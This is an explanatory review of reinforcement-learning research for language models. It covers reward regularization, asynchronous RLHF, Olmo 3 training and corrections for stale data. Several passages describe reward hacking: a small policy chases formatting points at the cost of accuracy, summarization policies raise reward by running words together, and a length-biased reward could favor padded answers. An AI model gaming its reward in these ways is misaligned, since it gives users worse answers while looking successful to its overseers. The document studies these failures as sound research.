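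Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, omit the KL penalty when a rule checks the answers. The GSM8K results partly support this choice, since the KL penalty lowered accuracy in that setting, but they also suggest that some regularization still helps. The reward gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting. Without regularization, the 0.5B policy concentrated on the easier formatting points and lost some accuracy.

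The paper also counts uneven progress on MATH, a harder set of problems, as a form of reward hacking. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularization and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. These differences are small, and calling this reward hacking seems to stretch the term, since the policy exploited no error in the reward and improved most where points were easiest to earn.

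### Where the argument could fail

The theory assumes that a policy chooses points in a continuous space, with random variation around an average. Language models choose discrete tokens, and the distance between two responses has no obvious definition. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring closeness of meaning, perhaps through the model's internal representations. Even then, the true reward may not be smooth, because two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by one digit when only one is correct. The reward should differ sharply in that case, so the good results on mathematics support the method more than the theory behind it.

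A more practical danger is a reward that is wrong over a broad range of answers. A reward model with a steady preference for longer answers might produce no sharp peaks, because each added sentence would raise the score only a little. Gradient regularization would then give the policy no reason to avoid padding its answers, and a small gradient would wrongly suggest that the reward was accurate. The paper acknowledges that the method could cause reward hacking by favoring flat peaks where the reward is wrong. This did not occur in the experiments, but they included no model larger than 3 billion parameters.

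Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer indirect support in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted one particular wrong answer to each question, and varied how many of the 64 questions shared the same wrong answer. In all ten runs at one learning rate, training suppressed errors that the checker accepted on only one question and amplified an error that it accepted on every question. Because the network uses the same parameters for all questions, rejecting a wrong answer on one question makes the network less likely to give that answer on others.

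A KL penalty interfered with this useful suppression. For errors specific to one question, a strong penalty kept the network close to its original mix of right and wrong answers and cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is "not a free defense" and cite Ackermann and colleagues for a compatible conclusion. They did not test gradient regularization, so their results show only a weakness of the KL penalty, not whether a gradient penalty would stop a policy from exploiting an error that the checker accepts everywhere.

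## Asynchronous reinforcement learning and its use in the Olmo models

Noukhovitch's work on asynchronous RLHF aims to make a policy learn faster, whereas Elastic Reset and gradient regularization aim to improve what it learns. The asynchronous experiments build on an earlier project, led by Shengyi Huang, to reproduce an RLHF result from OpenAI.

### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization work

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Outside researchers found OpenAI's RLHF work hard to reproduce, partly because small coding choices can determine whether training succeeds. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the process from scratch and documented more than 20 such choices.

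Programmers often pad short examples to a common length with the same special token that marks the end of a text. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the end token, and the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on. The team used separate tokens and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end token, because the reward model had only learned to score finished summaries.

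The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds and a single learning rate. Larger models did better, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9B model's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

Two of the 1B runs failed even though their reward rose. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time because the policy had learned to run words together without spaces. The 1B reward model was unreliable from the start, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the 6.9B reward model agreed on 77%.

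Noukhovitch helped check the early design choices and led the analysis of calibration, meaning whether a reward model is right as often as its scores imply. The reward models were more accurate when the gap between two scores was larger, but their accuracy did not fully match the Bradley–Terry predictions.

*Asynchronous RLHF* took most of its test setup from this project, including the data processing, the training settings and the largest reward model, which served as the "gold" judge. In the summarization results below, a win rate is the share of summaries that this model scored above the human-written ones.

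### Running generation and training in parallel

Generating responses and training on them call for different software. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM, a library built for generation, produced text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as the Transformers library they used for training. Developers can give each program its own processors, but in on-policy training one group sits idle while the other works. Running both programs on the same processors avoids this idle time, but it takes up memory and needs constant maintenance. For example, NVIDIA's engineers spent six weeks updating the generation software inside their RLHF library, and a newer version of that software came out the week they finished.

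Asynchronous RLHF keeps both groups of processors busy by training on one batch while the model writes the next. The design follows Cleanba, an earlier framework by Huang and others for asynchronous RL. The starting model, version 0, first writes batch A. The next three updates then run as follows:

| Update | Training processors | Generation processors, at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train version 0 on batch A to get version 1 | Version 0 writes batch B |
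| 2 | Train version 1 on batch B to get version 2 | Version 1 writes batch C |
| 3 | Train version 2 on batch C to get version 3 | Version 2 writes batch D |

From the second update onward, the policy learns from responses that its previous version generated, so the data is one step off-policy. In an experiment with Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, generating a batch took 21 seconds and training on it took 33. Three updates would take 162 seconds if generation and training alternated, but ideally 120 if they ran in parallel, with 21 seconds to generate the first batch and 33 for each update.

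### How much stale data the policy can tolerate

To measure the harm from older data, the team generated N mini-batches at once and then trained on them one after another. The first update uses fresh data, but by the last one the policy is N − 1 updates ahead of the version that generated the responses. The team varied N from 1 to 64, with 512 responses per mini-batch and 256 updates per run.

With PPO, the win rate was highest at N = 1, almost as high at N = 2, and lower as N grew. But when the team plotted win rate against drift, all the runs fell on roughly the same curve. Stale data slowed PPO down without worsening the trade-off between reward and drift. The result at N = 2 is encouraging for the asynchronous method, although only half the updates at N = 2 are one step behind, compared with nearly all of them in the asynchronous method.

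The team then compared PPO with two other algorithms. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) writes several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. *Online DPO* writes two responses, has the reward model pick the better one, y₊, over the worse one, y₋, and maximizes

ln σ(β × [ln(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))])

This makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The effect weakens as the gap between them grows, and the comparison with the reference model replaces a separate KL penalty.

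PPO did best on fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as the data aged. At N = 4, Online DPO reached a higher win rate than either with less drift, and at N = 64 it was the only one of the three that still learned a reasonable amount. The team suggests that the explicit contrast between a good and a bad response helps. Having two responses to choose from does not explain the result, because imitating the better of the two did not hold up on stale data.

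Another possible explanation is that Online DPO does not use the correction weights that can let a few stale responses dominate an update. But omitting the weights is not enough by itself, because a version of RLOO without them fell to a win rate of zero at N = 16. The team had to add PPO-style weights to make RLOO a fair competitor.

Larger policies also tolerated stale data better. With Online DPO, a 410-million-parameter policy ended far from its best result at N = 16 and 32, whereas a 2.8B policy stayed close to its best even at N = 64. Enlarging the reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, but did not make it more tolerant of stale data. If the pattern holds beyond the three sizes and one task tested, asynchronous training suits the large models that most need the time savings.

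### Using the remaining idle time

Generation and training rarely take the same amount of time, so some processors still wait. When generation is slower, the trainer can use each batch two or three times. This raised the win rate of the two smaller models with the same number of generated responses, but increased drift.

When training is slower than generation, the model can write four responses to each prompt instead of two, and Online DPO can learn from the best and worst. This roughly doubled the gap in reward within each pair, and the team could halve the number of updates. Training the 2.8B model this way was 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. Both methods speed up training but increase drift, which Elastic Reset was designed to limit.

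### How much time the method saves

The two larger tests compared asynchronous and synchronous Online DPO. In the first, the team trained LLaMA 3.1 8B as a chatbot, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time with either method. In the second, they trained Rho 1B, a small model already trained partly on mathematical text, on the GSM8K problems. It reached 52.6% accuracy with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training. Neither test showed a loss of quality from training on data one step old.

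The paper reports that asynchronous training is 38% faster for LLaMA and 68% faster for Rho. The table compares the reported times, which are in minutes except in the first row, where no unit is stated.

| Experiment | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, main results | 230 | 142 | 38% | 62% |
| LLaMA, appendix | 213 | 154 | 28% | 38% |
| LLaMA with PPO | 507 | 446 | 12% | 14% |
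| Rho | 218 | 129 | 41% | 69% |

In the main results, asynchronous training takes 38% less time than synchronous training for LLaMA and is 68% faster for Rho. The Rho speedup is equivalent to a 41% time saving, so the two results are close. However, the appendix gives different times for the same LLaMA comparison, which amount to a 38% gain in speed and a 28% saving in time. The appendix also breaks down each training step, which takes 54 seconds in synchronous training and 39 in asynchronous training. This agrees with the appendix's totals, so 28% is probably the better estimate for LLaMA. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, an earlier workshop abstract, claimed that LLaMA trained in half the synchronous time.

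Asynchronous steps with LLaMA took 39 seconds instead of the ideal 33. The team attributes the delay to a limit on how Python runs parallel tasks and the time needed to copy new parameters to the generation processor.

The summarization runs are weaker evidence about speed because they changed the software as well as the schedule. The 2.8B model trained 25% faster asynchronously, but the synchronous version generated its responses with the slower Transformers library, while the asynchronous one used vLLM. The LLaMA and Rho tests used vLLM for both versions. Even so, Noukhovitch and his coauthors thought that well-optimized synchronous libraries would "likely outperform" their setup, so the results are better evidence for the asynchronous schedule than for their particular implementation.

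Noukhovitch proposed the idea, led the project, and wrote the code and ran the experiments for summarization. Huang ran the large-scale experiments and wrote key parts of the asynchronous code. Xhonneux helped with the summarization runs, Hosseini wrote some early code, and Agarwal and Courville advised.

### From Tulu 3 to Olmo 3

The one-step method became part of Open-Instruct, Ai2's open-source training library, and Ai2 used it for Tulu 3, a family of models with a published training recipe. Noukhovitch lists asynchronous RLHF, active sampling and in-flight updates as the main techniques in their work on Open-Instruct. They also made corrections to PPO and GRPO in Hugging Face's TRL library.

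All three techniques appear in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its next series of models. The reasoning models write responses averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so generation takes far longer than training. In one typical run, each step took 1,000 seconds, and training needed 125 of them. Running the two in parallel saves at most those 125 seconds, or 11% of the 1,125 seconds that alternating them would take, so most of the potential savings were in generation.

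The Olmo team used *continuous batching*, in which a processor starts a new response as soon as it finishes one, instead of waiting for the longest response in the batch. Waiting could have wasted up to 54% of the computing time. The team also used *in-flight updates*, an idea from a system called PipelineRL, to replace the model's parameters while it is still generating a response. A single response can therefore begin under one version of the policy and end under another.

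| Training software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 version | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better handling of parallel tasks | 1,358 |
| With in-flight updates | 2,949 |

These figures come from a two-hour benchmark on two machines. A full training run of the 7B reasoning model took about 15 days with an early version of the software, and a run with the newer version reached similar performance in six days.

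*Active sampling* discards GRPO groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, since there is no difference between them to learn from, and requests new groups until the batch is full. Ai2 adopted Noukhovitch's asynchronous schedule but built Olmo's training on GRPO rather than Online DPO, the algorithm that had been most robust to stale data.

### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Noukhovitch led the RL-Zero effort, which applies RL directly to a base model, before any training on demonstrations or preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made this approach prominent with R1-Zero, and it became a standard way to compare RL algorithms.

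Those comparisons can overstate the effect of RL. Most researchers start from models whose developers release the parameters but not the training data. If that data included the test questions, RL may only help the model recall the answers. Researchers have found cases where spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether the answer is correct, raised scores as much as real ones. Fixing a bad prompt template can also raise scores more than the RL itself.

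Olmo 3's training data is public, so the RL-Zero team could check whether its questions overlapped with that data. To build the mathematics set, the team grouped similar questions from three large collections, kept one from each group, and added a fourth collection. It then removed questions that overlapped with the earlier training data or the tests, and those the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left about 13,300. RL-Zero also has sets for code, precise instruction following and general chat, and a mixture of all four. The prompts use plain wording because the base model had seen little special formatting.

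On the main test, the American mathematics competition AIME, the 7B model improved sharply over the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts also rose, which suggests that RL did more than make the model repeat answers it could already find. The model's starting and final scores were close to those of DAPO, a well-known experiment that used a 32B Qwen model and about ten times as many steps. This makes RL-Zero attractive as a benchmark that requires little compute, but it does not show that Olmo's algorithm is better, because the base models also differ.

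The team also trained with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness, to check whether test answers had leaked into the training data. If such rewards raise a test score, the model may be recalling leaked answers. The team concluded from this check that its decontamination had worked.

In RL-Zero, the model trained on the mixture also improved in every area, but less than models trained on one area alone, a problem that would not show up on single-subject benchmarks. The team also compared two early base models and found that one with too little reasoning material in its training data never learned to write longer solutions or check its own work. RL results can therefore depend heavily on what the base model learned beforehand.

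### Learning from older responses

One step of delay did little harm in Noukhovitch's experiments, but longer responses and larger systems create longer delays. *Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer et al., 2026), on which Noukhovitch is fourth of six authors, distinguishes two kinds of lag. *Backward lag* is the gap that already exists when training on a batch begins, as in the one-step method. *Forward lag* builds up as the policy is updated several times on the same batch.

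PPO and GRPO normally control lag by *clipping*, which discards updates that would push a token's probability further outside a fixed range around its old value. For example, if a token's probability has risen from 20% to 30%, the ratio of new to old is 1.5. With an upper limit of 1.27, clipping prevents the probability from being pushed any higher, even if the rest of the policy has barely changed.

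The new method, VACO, looks at the whole batch first. It estimates the total change as

½ × average of |current probability / old probability − 1|

If the other 99 tokens in a batch of 100 have not changed, the estimate is only 0.0025, so VACO uses all the data. When the estimate passes a threshold, VACO drops only the tokens whose updates would move the policy further away. A second component recalculates advantages for the current policy to correct backward lag.

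The team tested the filter by training a 0.5B Qwen model on GSM8K with N from 1 to 32. Accuracy fell as N rose under ordinary clipping, but VACO preserved much more of it. At N = 4 and 8, VACO dropped no data while clipping was active throughout, which suggests that clipping discards useful data. The language-model test had no backward lag, so it did not test the correction for that lag. The asynchronous tests used simulated robots, so it is still unclear how well the full method works in asynchronous training of language models.

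Luke Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, studied why training on very old data collapses. The correction weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response's weight is about 21,000. The team measures how evenly the weights are spread with the *effective sample size*:

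(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it drops to 1.7. When a 7B Qwen model was trained on data ten steps old, the effective sample size collapsed before accuracy did.

Their method, VCPO, scales each update by the square root of the effective share of the batch. In the four-response example, it would cut the update by about a third. To reduce noise from heavily weighted responses, it also changes the baseline it subtracts from rewards. Training stayed stable with data up to 128 steps old. The largest practical gain came with a delay of only two steps, when a model learning to use tools matched the best synchronous accuracy in 42 hours instead of 105. That delay is close to the one step in Noukhovitch's original design, and the result suggests that most of the benefit may not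 require very old data.

Other researchers are now working on the details of asynchronous systems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay while the model writes a response from the delay while the finished response waits for training, and proposes a rule for rejecting the stalest responses. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a modified form of GRPO converges despite random delays. It describes asynchronous training as increasingly common in RL systems, while Honari and colleagues call it standard.

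These are researchers' descriptions of their field, not counts of how many developers use the method, but they fit a prediction Noukhovitch and colleagues made in the ICLR paper. They expected asynchronous RLHF to become "a computational necessity" as models and tasks grew, because RL for games had already moved to asynchronous training. Asynchronous training has spread much as they expected, though synchronous training remains possible and researchers still try to match its accuracy with the faster methods.
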